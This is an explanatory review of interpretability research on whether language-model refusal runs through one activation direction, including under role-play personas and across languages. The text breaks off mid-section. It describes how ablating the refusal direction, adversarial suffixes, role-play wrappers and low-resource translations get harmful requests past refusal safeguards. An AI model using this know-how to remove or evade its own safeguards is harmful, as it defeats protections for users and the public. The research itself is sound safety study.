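# Do Language Models Refuse Through One Shared Activation Direction, Including in Role-Play?

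## How a chat model refuses, and what an activation direction is

A chat model is a language model that its developer has trained to hold a conversation and follow instructions. Nearly all chat models also refuse some requests, such as for help with building a bomb or committing fraud. These refusals are one of the main safeguards against misuse. The model produces them by computing with numbers, not by consulting written rules. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that refusal in each of 13 open chat models depends on one direction in the model's internal activations. Their experiments tested the models' ordinary voice. A chat model can also speak as a pirate or a film villain when asked, and it is much less clear whether the same direction controls what it refuses in character.

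### From a message to a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token, appends one, and repeats. According to *Chat templates*, a developers' guide from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, a chat model also works by continuing a sequence, which a *chat template* builds from the conversation. The template inserts control tokens that mark who is speaking. A typical sequence opens with a system message (general instructions for the model), continues with the user's message, and ends with a few *assistant-start tokens*, which mark the start of the assistant's reply. Without them, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Formats vary, and some models have no special tokens for opening the reply, so researchers use whatever template tokens follow the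 request.

Much of the research on refusal focuses on these tokens because they are the last ones the model processes before it replies. By then it has read the whole request, and it computes the first word of the reply from the final token's internal state.

That internal state is a vector, a long list of numbers, and every token has one. The model passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. The layers never replace the vector. They read it and add to it:

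$$\mathbf{x}^{(l+1)} = \mathbf{x}^{(l)} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}^{(l)}$ is one token's vector at the start of layer $l$. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the *residual stream*. They describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all the layers pass information through it. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

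Their analysis also gives a reason to look for directions. The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status, because rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, leaves the model's behavior unchanged. So there is no reason to expect any single coordinate to represent refusal. A concept could still correspond to a direction, meaning a fixed combination of all the coordinates. Many researchers think models store many concepts this way. This hypothesis has a fair amount of support, and the work on refusal relies on it.

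### How training teaches refusal

A model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training, where it learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the next phase, *post-training*, as adjusting the model's parameters on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" so that responses the developer likes become more probable and those it dislikes become less probable.

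A chat model learns to refuse through the same training as its other behavior. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers, some of which are polite refusals of harmful requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites work from 2023 in which making roughly 5% of the examples refusals was often enough for the model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model writes its own answers and each one is scored. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI carries out both stages. Its earlier models learned to either comply fully or refuse outright. For GPT-5, OpenAI multiplied a helpfulness score by a safety score, both between 0 and 1. A clearly unsafe answer therefore scores zero however helpful it is, while a general answer that leaves out the dangerous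 specifics can still score well.

This change complicates the research because most experiments treat refusal as a yes-or-no outcome, and a careful partial answer fits neither category. The training method may also affect how a model computes refusal. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) taught refusal to three models by three different methods and found that the method, as well as the data, changed this computation. A result from one family of models is therefore weak evidence about another.

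### Finding a direction and editing it

The standard recipe for finding a direction is *difference-in-means*. Run the model on a set of harmful requests and record the residual-stream vector at some layer and token, usually one of the template tokens after the request. Do the same for a set of harmless requests. Average each set and subtract:

$$\mathbf{r} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmful}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmless}}$$

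Averaging mostly cancels out the variation in topic, length and phrasing within each set, leaving whatever differs systematically between the two sets, including differences unrelated to harmfulness. Arditi and colleagues drew their harmful requests from safety benchmarks and their harmless ones from a general instruction dataset, so a consistent difference in style between the sources could affect $\mathbf{r}$. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) controlled for this more carefully in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. For every harmful request, they wrote a benign one with the same topic, grammatical form and output format.

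The vector $\mathbf{r}$ has a length as well as a direction. Dividing by the length gives the unit vector $\hat{\mathbf{r}} = \mathbf{r}/\|\mathbf{r}\|$, which keeps only the direction. Two measurements then come up constantly. The *projection* of an activation $\mathbf{x}$ onto the direction is the dot product $\langle \mathbf{x}, \hat{\mathbf{r}} \rangle$, and it gives how far $\mathbf{x}$ extends along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$. *Cosine similarity* ignores length and compares only where two vectors point:

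$$\cos(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{r}) = \frac{\langle \mathbf{x}, \mathbf{r} \rangle}{\|\mathbf{x}\|\,\|\mathbf{r}\|}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. In a space of several thousand dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. So even a cosine of 0.3 between two independently found directions would be a real resemblance.

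There are also two edits. *Adding* the direction shifts an activation by $\mathbf{r}$, and *removing* it subtracts the component along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \mathbf{r} \qquad\qquad \mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \langle \mathbf{x}, \hat{\mathbf{r}} \rangle\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

Changing behaviour by adding a vector while the model runs goes by the name of *steering*.

Suppose the residual stream had two numbers instead of thousands, and harmful requests averaged (4, 1) while harmless ones averaged (1, 1). Then **r** would be (3, 0), and its unit vector would be (1, 0). The second number, which might track the language of the request, has the same average in both sets, so it contributes nothing to **r**.

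Suppose a harmful request has the activation (3.5, 2). Its projection onto the direction is 3.5, and its cosine similarity with **r** is about 0.87. Removing the direction leaves (0, 2). Adding **r** to a harmless request at (1, 2) moves it to (4, 2), so its first coordinate now matches the harmful average. If this direction controls refusal, the model should stop refusing the harmful request and start refusing the harmless one.

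Removal sets the harmful request's first coordinate to 0, but harmless requests average 1, so the result still differs from a typical harmless request. A value of 0 may be rare in normal operation, so careful experiments also check that the edited model still writes coherent text and can still do its other tasks.

### What an edit proves

A direction that separates refused requests from answered ones may not explain much about why the model refuses. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as its worked example of this problem. Activations at some layer can predict refusal even if that layer plays no part in producing it. Earlier layers might encode some other concept, such as alarming vocabulary, that influences both the activations and the refusal by separate routes.

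An intervention is stronger evidence because the experimenter changes the activation while holding the prompt fixed, so the edit caused any rise or fall in refusals. Researchers then say that the direction *mediates* refusal, meaning that editing it causes the behaviour to change. But this doesn't show that the direction is the only mechanism, or that the effect extends beyond the tested conditions to new kinds of prompt. Joshi and colleagues, who had verbs such as "mediates" in mind, examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the methods supported.

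Papers in this area often describe a direction as "necessary and sufficient", but in a weaker sense than in logic. If removing the direction stops the model from refusing, the direction was necessary for refusal on those prompts. If adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests, it was sufficient to cause refusal in that setting. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, cautions that the added vector may bypass the computation that would normally produce it, so causing refusal this way doesn't necessarily show what the model does on its own.

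A direction can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show why with toy circuits, and their point also applies to directions. If a model refuses whenever *either* of two signals is present, adding one is enough to cause a refusal, but removing it doesn't stop the refusal while the other remains. If the model requires *both* signals, removing either one stops the refusal, but adding only one doesn't cause it. Real models do contain backup components that take over when an experimenter disables the usual ones, so a refusal that persists after a direction is removed is poor evidence that the model wasn't using that direction.

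The refusal direction may also not be unique. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that infinitely many different vectors can have equivalent effects on behaviour, because large parts of activation space have no effect on the output. If the toy model had a third coordinate that no later layer uses, adding (3, 0, 5) would do exactly what adding (3, 0, 0) does. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) calls an effect *specific* only if matched random edits fail to reproduce it. This control rules out the possibility that any sufficiently large disturbance would have the same effect, but not the possibility that other well-chosen vectors would. None of these tests establishes what a direction means. Arditi and colleagues concede that theirs might represent "harm" or "danger", or no clear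 concept at all.

### Characters, and two ways of saying no

Pre-training text contains many speakers, and a model that predicts it well learns to continue it in the manner of any of them. A *persona* is a character the model enacts, with its traits and way of speaking. An early essay that took this view, *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), described how a chat system plays whatever part the dialogue has set up and how a user can coax it, deliberately or not, into a quite different one.

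Post-training gives the model a default character, helpful and polite, usually called *the Assistant*. Marks and colleagues' persona selection model is a general account of model behaviour based on this idea. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this character in the activations. They had three models answer questions in 275 roles, then subtracted the average activation of the fully played roles from that of the default Assistant. This is difference-in-means again, applied to characters instead of requests. The resulting direction, the *Assistant Axis*, measures how far a model has moved from its default persona.

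Most role-play is harmless. In an example from Hugging Face, a system message asks the model to respond in the style of a pirate, and the model explains in that style that humans cannot eat helicopters. Chowdhury and colleagues study harmful requests placed inside a *role-play wrapper* (a persona, a scenario and instructions for the response). The request is unchanged and still stated openly, but with the wrapper around it, the model sometimes no longer refuses.

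"Refusal" can mean two things here. Suppose a user asks a model playing a pirate how to poison a rival crew. The model might give an *in-character refusal*, in which the pirate says that he fights with a cutlass and will have no part in poison. Or it might drop the role and decline with an apology and a reminder that it is an AI. Both replies withhold the information, but they could come from quite different computations, and only an in-character refusal shows that a persona other than the Assistant can decline.

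A developer may want either of the two, depending on the product. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), a method for testing whether models keep to an assigned role, includes a specification for a game villain. The villain must stay menacing throughout ordinary fictional conflict but de-escalate at once if the player gives an explicit real-world safety signal. The model fails if it lapses into acting as a helpful assistant during ordinary play or if it ignores the signal.

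The distinction between refusing in and out of character also affects measured refusal rates. Arditi and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI", and used a separate classifier for harmful content. A phrase search detects refusals in which the model drops the character, but can easily miss those made in character, such as the pirate's. The rubric in *Persistent Personas* (2025) counts any explicit statement of unwillingness, but not mockery or a hostile answer in a character's voice. Lu and colleagues grade how fully the model took on the role, and their lowest grade combines refusals with plain failures to play the part. Refusal rates from these studies are hard to compare because the methods differ so much.

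### Three hypotheses and what each predicts

Refusal might be *model-wide*, working the same way under every persona. It might be *per-character*, a trait of the Assistant that other personas lack or implement differently. Or it might be *gated*, with one shared mechanism and the current persona controlling whether it is active. If a researcher finds the refusal direction under the Assistant and then gives the model another persona, these hypotheses predict different results for three measurements.

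| Measurement under the new persona | Model-wide | Per-character | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the same direction turn up? | Yes, with high cosine similarity | No, or only a loose resemblance | Yes, with high cosine similarity |
| How active is it on harmful requests? | About as active as under the Assistant | Weakly, even if the character refuses | Strongly for a character who would decline, weakly for one who would go along |
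| Does editing it change refusal? | Yes, much as under the Assistant | Little, unless adding it brings the Assistant back | Yes, if the edit comes after the gate; adding it can restore a refusal that the persona suppressed |

Because of the "unless" in the per-character column, one has to read the reply when adding the direction makes a villain refuse. A refusal in the villain's own voice is evidence against the per-character view, but an apology from an AI may only mean that the edit pushed the model back into its default role.

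Finding a shared direction counts against the per-character hypothesis. By itself it does nothing to decide between model-wide and gated, since both predict it, and cosine similarity is blind to the very thing that would tell them apart. Return to the toy model, where the contrast between harmful and harmless requests under the Assistant is **r** = (3, 0). Let the contrast under a villain be **d** = (0.6, 0). The cosine similarity between them is exactly 1, a perfect match, and yet the signal has lost four fifths of its strength. Chowdhury and colleagues use a measure that does register the loss:

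$$\rho = \frac{\langle \mathbf{d}, \mathbf{r} \rangle}{\|\mathbf{r}\|^2} = \frac{0.6 \times 3}{9} = 0.2$$

A value near 1 means the contrast along the original direction is as strong as it was without the role-play, and a value near 0 means little of it remains.

A low value could also occur without a gate, because the model may treat the request as less harmful inside a story. In that case its assessment of the harm has changed, and the route from that assessment to refusal could be intact. Telling these explanations apart requires a second measurement, at the request itself, of whether the model still treats it as harmful. The top row of the table is also hard to interpret if the villain never refuses, because the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests then can't reflect refusal. A match with the Assistant's direction might mean only that the model represents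 harm the same way for both characters.

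## The case that one direction carries refusal for all harmful requests

The model-wide hypothesis rests mostly on experiments without role-play. In April 2024, in a forum post titled *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, Arditi and colleagues proposed that many kinds of harmful request activate a single "refusal feature", and that the model refuses once this feature is in the residual stream. A model could instead have learned separate ways of refusing requests for malware, a defamatory article and help with tax fraud, which have little in common. If all refusals depend on the one feature, erasing it should stop the model from refusing anything, and adding it should make the model refuse even harmless requests.

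### The original experiment

The full paper, which appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference later that year, tested both predictions on 13 open chat models. They came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and ranged from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters.

For each model, Arditi and colleagues computed average activations from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, and kept another 32 of each for validation. They took the difference between the two averages at every layer and every template token after the request, and treated each difference as a candidate vector. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with 32 layers and five such tokens, has 160 candidates.

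They then needed to choose one. Generating and grading full replies for every candidate would have been slow, so they used a shortcut based on the first token of the reply. Refusals tend to open in a few predictable ways, such as with "I" in Llama models and with "I" or "As" in Qwen models. If $P$ is the total probability that the model assigns to those openings, the log-odds of refusal are

$$\log \frac{P}{1-P}$$

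A model that puts 90% of its probability on refusal openings scores about 2.2, and one that puts 10% there scores about −2.2. The researchers chose the candidate whose removal lowered this score most on the harmful validation requests. Adding the candidate also had to push harmless requests towards refusal, and removing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless requests nearly unchanged. They excluded candidates from the last fifth of the layers, where a vector might block the word "I" instead of affecting any decision to refuse.

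To remove the direction, the researchers subtracted it at every layer and every token, because otherwise a later layer could write it back into the residual stream. To add it, they needed to edit only the layer where they had found it. They added the vector at its original length, so the shift was as large as the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests.

The final test used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark that covers ten kinds of misuse, including malware, fraud, disinformation and physical harm. The researchers gave each model two scores. The refusal score was the share of replies that contained a stock refusal phrase, and the safety score was the share that Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, judged safe. The safety score matters because a model could stop using refusal phrases and still give no harmful information.

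The unedited models refused nearly all of these requests. Removing the direction sharply reduced refusals in all 13 models, which gave unsafe answers instead. How often the Llama 2 models still refused depended on whether the default system prompt was included.

Adding the direction had the opposite effect, making the models refuse most of 100 harmless requests. In one example, Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga and warned that yoga could be dangerous. The model gave a reason for refusing, as if the request were harmful, rather than just opening with an apology. So the edit seems to act on something earlier than the choice of words, though one example isn't enough to show what that is.

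Replications on newer models have found effects of similar size. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5-14B. Removing the direction raised the model's compliance with harmful English requests from 4.9% to 99.8%.

The direction also tracks refusal when nobody edits the activations. Arditi and colleagues looked at adversarial suffixes, which are strings found by automated search that stop a model from refusing when added to the end of a request. In Qwen 1.8B, one such suffix lowered the activation's similarity to the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while a random suffix of the same length left it high. With the adversarial suffix, the attention heads that contributed most to the direction also shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. This evidence comes from one small model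 and one suffix, but it suggests that the direction is part of the process that normally leads the model to refuse.

### Why success on new requests suggests a shared representation

The direction was computed from requests on a mix of topics, and it also worked on requests outside that set. That would be surprising if each topic had its own refusal mechanism.

Suppose a model had ten separate refusal signals, one for each topic, and suppose they had equal lengths and pointed in perpendicular directions. An even mixture of topics would give a difference in means that was the average of all ten. Removing that average direction from a request about one topic would leave most of that topic's own signal in place. With $k$ topics, the fraction left is

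$$1 - \frac{1}{k}$$

which is 0.9 for ten topics. A topic missing from the mixture would lose nothing at all. The model should then have gone on refusing most requests, and it didn't.

Ten separate signals could produce the observed result if later layers added them together and responded only to the total. Removing the average direction would then stop every refusal, because the average and the total point the same way. But the model would still have one quantity that controls refusal whatever the topic, which is most of the bottleneck hypothesis. The experiment can't show whether the topics share a representation from early on or only converge just before the decision.

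The test requests didn't overlap with the ones used to find the direction, but their topics did, because the source datasets already included hacking, fraud and violence. So the main experiment shows that the direction transfers to new requests, mostly of familiar kinds. A stricter experiment would leave out a whole topic when computing the direction and then test on that topic alone.

### What the design leaves open

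Each request was a short user message with no conversation before it. Real conversations can be long, and models now often work with documents and software tools. Later work on tool-using models only partly replicated the result.

The phrase search misses refusals in unusual words, and it counts a reply as a refusal even if the reply opens with "I'm sorry" and then answers the question. Llama Guard corrects some of these errors because it classifies replies by whether their content is harmful. It would still label a confused or evasive reply safe, so a fall in refusals is convincing only when the safety score also falls, as it did here.

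A third concern is that the researchers picked the vector because it worked. Reporting the best of 160 candidates probably overstates how well a typical candidate does. Testing on fresh requests protects against a vector that only suits the validation set. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because random directions are almost perpendicular to any given activation, so removing even the best of 160 would change almost nothing. Because of the selection, though, the result shows only that a direction with this effect exists in each model, not that the difference between harmful and harmless requests has this effect wherever one measures it. Arditi and colleagues say much the same and describe their work as an existence proof.

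### The same direction in other languages

Translation is in some ways a harder test than a new topic. A direction found in English might depend on English vocabulary or on a difference in style between the two sets of English prompts, and such a direction would be of little use in Thai.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) machine-translated the harmful and harmless prompts into 13 languages besides English for *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They tested models from the Yi, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on 572 harmful requests in each of the 14 languages. They then translated the replies back into English and used a classifier called WildGuard to classify whether the model had complied.

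Removing the English direction greatly increased compliance in the other languages in every model. Removing a direction computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts also brought compliance in the other languages close to or above 90% in nearly every case. With the English direction added instead, Gemma 2 9B complied with none of the harmful requests in most languages.

This is more impressive because refusals begin with different words in different languages. German refusals tend to open with "Ich" and Chinese ones with "我", so an edit that only made the English word "I" less likely would have had little effect on either. The direction must influence refusal before the model selects particular words, at a stage that seems to be common to the languages. Wang and colleagues also found that the directions for different languages were roughly parallel, with high cosine similarity at the layer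 and token used to extract them.

Translating a harmful request often gets it past a model, which is odd if the languages share a refusal direction. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of the requests in English but 29.2% in Korean. Wang and colleagues explain this by how well the model separates harmful requests from harmless ones in each language. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is near 1 when two groups form tight, distant clusters and near 0 when they overlap. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 for English and about 0.25 for Korean. Requests that got through tended to lie between the two clusters. When the researchers shifted the activations of these requests back towards those of refused ones, the model refused at least three quarters of them in every language they tried.

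On this account, the model has the same direction in Korean as in English, but harmful requests in Korean shift its activations less along that direction. The toy villain example in the previous section showed the same pattern, with a cosine similarity of 1 but only a fifth of the original signal.

Separation can't be the whole explanation. In the same Llama model, harmful and harmless requests were better separated in Yoruba (silhouette score 0.32) than in German (0.22), yet the model complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German.

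### Languages in which the model seldom refuses

Yoruba was the exception throughout. Removing the English direction raised Gemma's compliance in Yoruba from 57% to 87%, but adding it lowered compliance only to 28%. A direction computed from Yoruba prompts transferred poorly to other languages. Wang and colleagues therefore limited their claim to "safety-aligned" languages, those in which the model already refuses reliably.

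Yoruba was also the only clearly low-resource language in the set, so its results could have been specific to Yoruba. Ivanova added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that Qwen2.5-14B complied with in each language, depending on which language's direction she had removed.

| Direction removed | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
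|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

The English direction worked in all four languages. In Bashkir and Tajik, the model already complied with most requests, so compliance could rise only slightly. In Bashkir, for example, the refusal rate fell from about 12% before the edit to about 2% after it. The few refusals in these languages seem to depend on the same direction as refusals in English.

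The directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik did much worse. Removing the Bashkir direction had almost no effect on English requests, and it made the model comply less often with Bashkir requests. Ivanova concludes that universality is a matter of degree and depends on how well the model refuses in the source language.

I think this is less damaging to the idea of a shared mechanism than it first appears.

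Difference-in-means needs examples of refusal, and a model that complies with nine in ten harmful requests provides very few. The direction extracted from Bashkir may therefore be poor only because there were too few refusals to estimate it from. Ivanova extracted the directions at layer 30, where the Bashkir and English ones were almost perpendicular, but she found that the two languages' signals were most similar at layers 35 to 40. Her translations add some uncertainty, since she checked them using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi and was least confident in the Bashkir ones.

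The results of adding the English direction are harder to reconcile with a single refusal direction. In Belarusian, compliance fell from about 25% to 1%, but in Bashkir it fell only from 88% to 41%, and in Tajik from 92% to 43%. Adding the direction therefore didn't fully restore refusal in Bashkir and Tajik, even though removing it had eliminated nearly all the remaining refusals in both languages.

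Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, reached a more confident conclusion from 18 languages and three models. They paired each of 385 harmful requests with a harmless one of the same length and structure, which rules out some of the differences in style that affect other datasets. To test whether languages share more than one refusal direction, they fitted five perpendicular directions for each model and measured the average gap between harmful and harmless requests along each.

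Only the first direction worked well across languages. In Qwen2.5-7B its margin was 9.7 in English and averaged 5.3 in the other languages. In all three models, the remaining four directions had margins near or below zero outside English. Ifebi and colleagues call refusal across languages "effectively one-dimensional".

That supports the single-direction view, but the margins only measure how well a direction separates two sets of activations. This is weaker evidence than the result of an edit. The fitting procedure also started from the difference-in-means direction, which gave the first of the five directions an advantage.

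They attribute failures in low-resource languages to a refusal mechanism that is intact but receives too weak a signal. In Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, a simple classifier could usually identify harmful requests from the activations, even under conditions in which the model often complied. In the languages with the least training data, such as Yoruba and Zulu, the signal of harm faded in the later layers. But in Ivanova's experiment, adding the English direction at full strength restored only about half of the refusal in Bashkir and Tajik. It should have restored all of it if a weak signal were the only problem, so the processing that follows the direction may also work less well in those languages. The two studies used different models and mostly different languages, so this is more a tension between them than a refutation.

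### Tracing refusal in a commercial model

All of these experiments used open models, and nearly all looked for a direction by comparing averages. In 2025 Anthropic studied refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its commercial models, using *circuit tracing*, which can be used without assuming that refusal has one direction. The researchers trained a second network to break Haiku's internal activity into *features*, each of which responds to a recognisable kind of content, such as a particular chemical or a request for a weapon. They worked backwards from a single word of a reply to map the features that contributed to it.

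In one case, researchers asked Haiku for an advertisement about cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Haiku will write an advertisement for either product alone, but it refuses to promote the combination because mixing them produces a toxic gas. No single word in the request is alarming, so the model has to connect the two products to recognise the danger. Haiku usually begins a refusal with "I apologize", so the researchers started from the word "I" and traced what led the model to produce it.

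They also mapped how features connect in general, not just on one prompt. Features for specific harms, such as backdoors in software, fed into features that responded to many kinds of harmful request, which in turn fed into features that promoted refusal. This narrowing from specific harms to a general category is much what the bottleneck hypothesis predicts.

The specific features responded mostly to text like pre-training data, while the general ones typically responded to conversations in which a person asks an assistant for something harmful. When the researchers built a set of features from pre-training data alone, they found very few related to refusal. They suggest that a model learns about many separate harms in pre-training, and that fine-tuning then connects these to a general category that triggers refusal.

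If that is right, it would explain why the refusal direction works on so many topics. Developers can't write an example refusal for every harm, but if training connects the general category "harmful request" to refusal, the same connection can produce refusals for anything the model already recognises as harmful. The hypothesis also fits the results from Bashkir and Yoruba, where the model may connect requests to that category too weakly.

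Some of the evidence from Haiku is causal. In a separate case, the researchers artificially activated a feature for making bombs at a point where the model had failed to detect the danger, and the general "harmful request" features became active too. They had to set the first feature to ten times the strength it reached naturally later in the same reply, so the test shows that the connection exists but gives little evidence of how strong it usually is. The researchers also chose cases in which their method gave a clear picture, and they say that it often doesn't.

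In Haiku, the researchers found several dozen features that regularly contributed to refusal across 200 varied harmful requests. These features fell loosely into groups with different meanings, which suggested to them that the mechanism is more complicated than one linear test for harm. Later work on open models, including *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026), also argues for more than one direction.

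A model can have both dozens of features and one effective direction. Each feature adds its own vector to the residual stream, and these vectors could differ but still share a component. Removing that component would weaken all of them. But nobody in these studies ran both analyses on the same model, so it isn't known whether the general features in Haiku align with a direction like the one Arditi and colleagues found.

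### What the claim covers

The single-direction claim is that one direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests. In each model Arditi and colleagues tested, changing the activations along one direction was enough to turn refusal of these requests off or on. Wang and colleagues extend this result to languages in which the model already refuses reliably. Neither group's claim requires the direction to be the only thing involved, since a model could compute many other things about a harmful request before the results reach that direction.

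The claim also covers only refusals that concern harm. Models decline for other reasons, such as not knowing the answer. Anthropic found that Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default. Other features suppress them when the question involves a familiar name. If the question is about an obscure athlete, the "can't answer" features make Haiku say it has no record of that person. Such an apology can look much like a safety refusal, but a direction computed from harmful and harmless requests gives no particular reason to expect that the same mechanism produces both.

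This evidence, including the multilingual experiments, doesn't cover role-play either. Success across languages is good evidence that the direction doesn't depend on wording, because changing the language changes nearly every word the model reads and writes. But a model that refuses in both English and Thai is still answering as the Assistant each time, so the results would look the same whether the direction belonged to the whole model or only to that character.

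## The case that refusal has several parts

Arditi and colleagues showed that each model they tested has a direction that controls refusal of harmful requests, but this doesn't rule out others. Their method, difference-in-means, gives only one vector for each layer and token, so it couldn't have revealed several directions in the same place. It also can't separate recognising a harmful request from deciding to refuse it, because the two go together in ordinary examples. Later researchers used other methods and found both multiple directions and a separation between recognising harm and refusing. It is less clear whether the parts they found are separate mechanisms or different ways of acting on the same one.

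### A cone of refusal directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions with gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. They kept the model fixed and adjusted a single, initially random vector. At each step they scored the vector on three requirements. Removing it should make the model answer harmful requests, adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it should leave replies to harmless requests unchanged. They then shifted the vector slightly to improve the combined score.

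In seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, the resulting vectors controlled refusal about as well as difference-in-means did, with fewer side effects. Removing the difference-in-means direction lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, from 61.1 to 52.8. Removing the new direction lowered it only to 56.7. The difference-in-means direction therefore probably encodes something besides refusal.

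The next step was to search for whole regions of such directions. A *cone* is the set of all directions that one can make by mixing a few basis vectors in non-negative amounts:

$$\mathbf{r} = \lambda_1 \mathbf{b}_1 + \lambda_2 \mathbf{b}_2 + \dots + \lambda_n \mathbf{b}_n, \qquad \lambda_i \geq 0$$

The basis vectors are perpendicular, so a two-dimensional cone is a quarter of a plane. The cone excludes negative amounts of the basis vectors because they could cancel the effect on refusal. Every direction in a refusal cone has to control refusal, including the mixtures. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore optimised random mixtures along with the basis vectors and then tested 256 directions sampled from each cone.

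The researchers found refusal cones of up to five dimensions in every model. The larger cones contained more directions that worked poorly, especially in small models, and in Gemma 2 2B the benefit of extra dimensions levelled off at four. But a model with a four-dimensional refusal cone has four mutually perpendicular directions that each control refusal, and infinitely many between them that also do, so refusal can't literally be controlled by a single direction.

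### Perpendicular directions and separate mechanisms

A cone can exist even when a model has only one refusal signal. Take the two-number toy model again, with harmful requests at (4, 1) and harmless ones at (1, 1), and suppose it refuses whenever the first number is above 2.5. The second number has no effect on refusal. Now test two perpendicular directions, each of length 1:

| Direction | Harmful request after removing it | Harmless request after adding three units of it |
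|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | (2.08, −1.56), so the model answers | (2.8, 3.4), so the model refuses |
| (0.8, −0.6) | (1.92, 2.56), so the model answers | (3.4, −0.8), so the model refuses |

Both directions control refusal, and so does every mixture of them. The toy model has this two-dimensional refusal cone because moving along either direction changes the single number that determines refusal enough to cross the threshold. A real residual stream has thousands of dimensions, so it has room for many more such directions.

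Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether perpendicular directions are independent. They found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means one, removed each in turn, and measured how strongly the other appeared in the activations. Removing one has no immediate effect on the other, because they are perpendicular. But later layers compute new values from the edited activations, and in those layers each removal weakened the other direction, so the two were part of the same computation.

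This led them to a stricter standard, *representational independence*. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer. When the researchers repeated their search with a penalty for violating this standard, they still found several directions whose removal made models comply much more often than removing a random vector did, although each new direction had a weaker effect than the one before. In Gemma 2 2B, compliance rose steadily as they removed more of these directions together. Removing four or more raised compliance above the level reached by removing the difference-in-means direction. Removing several difference-in-means directions taken from different layers did not produce a similar gain.

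These results are harder to explain with one signal. If each removal took away another part of a single signal, compliance would also rise step by step, but it shouldn't pass the level reached by removing the whole signal at once. However, the difference-in-means direction may be an imperfect estimate of that signal, in which case removing it left part of the signal in place. The training also favoured similar mechanisms over different ones, since the example replies for every search came from models edited with the difference-in-means direction. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that using the same targets throughout may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

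They also checked that the first independent direction matters when nobody edits the model. An automated search found suffixes that weakened it and got harmful requests through 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction did. But the search also rewarded compliance directly, so the suffixes may have worked partly in ways that didn't involve this direction.

### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

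A cone contains many directions with the same effect. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, instead propose that recognising harm and refusing are two stages of processing. They had noticed that chat models refused far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the request were missing, even though the request was complete. This would make sense if a model recognises harm while reading the request and forms its refusal at the tokens that follow.

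To test this, they collected harmful requests that a model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused, without using any jailbreak. They then compared the activations for these requests with those for two reference groups, harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it accepted. They made this comparison at the last token of the request and again at the last template token.

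| Request | Closer group at the end of the request | Closer group after the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Harmful, refused | Harmless, accepted |
| Harmless but refused | Harmless, accepted | Harmful, refused |

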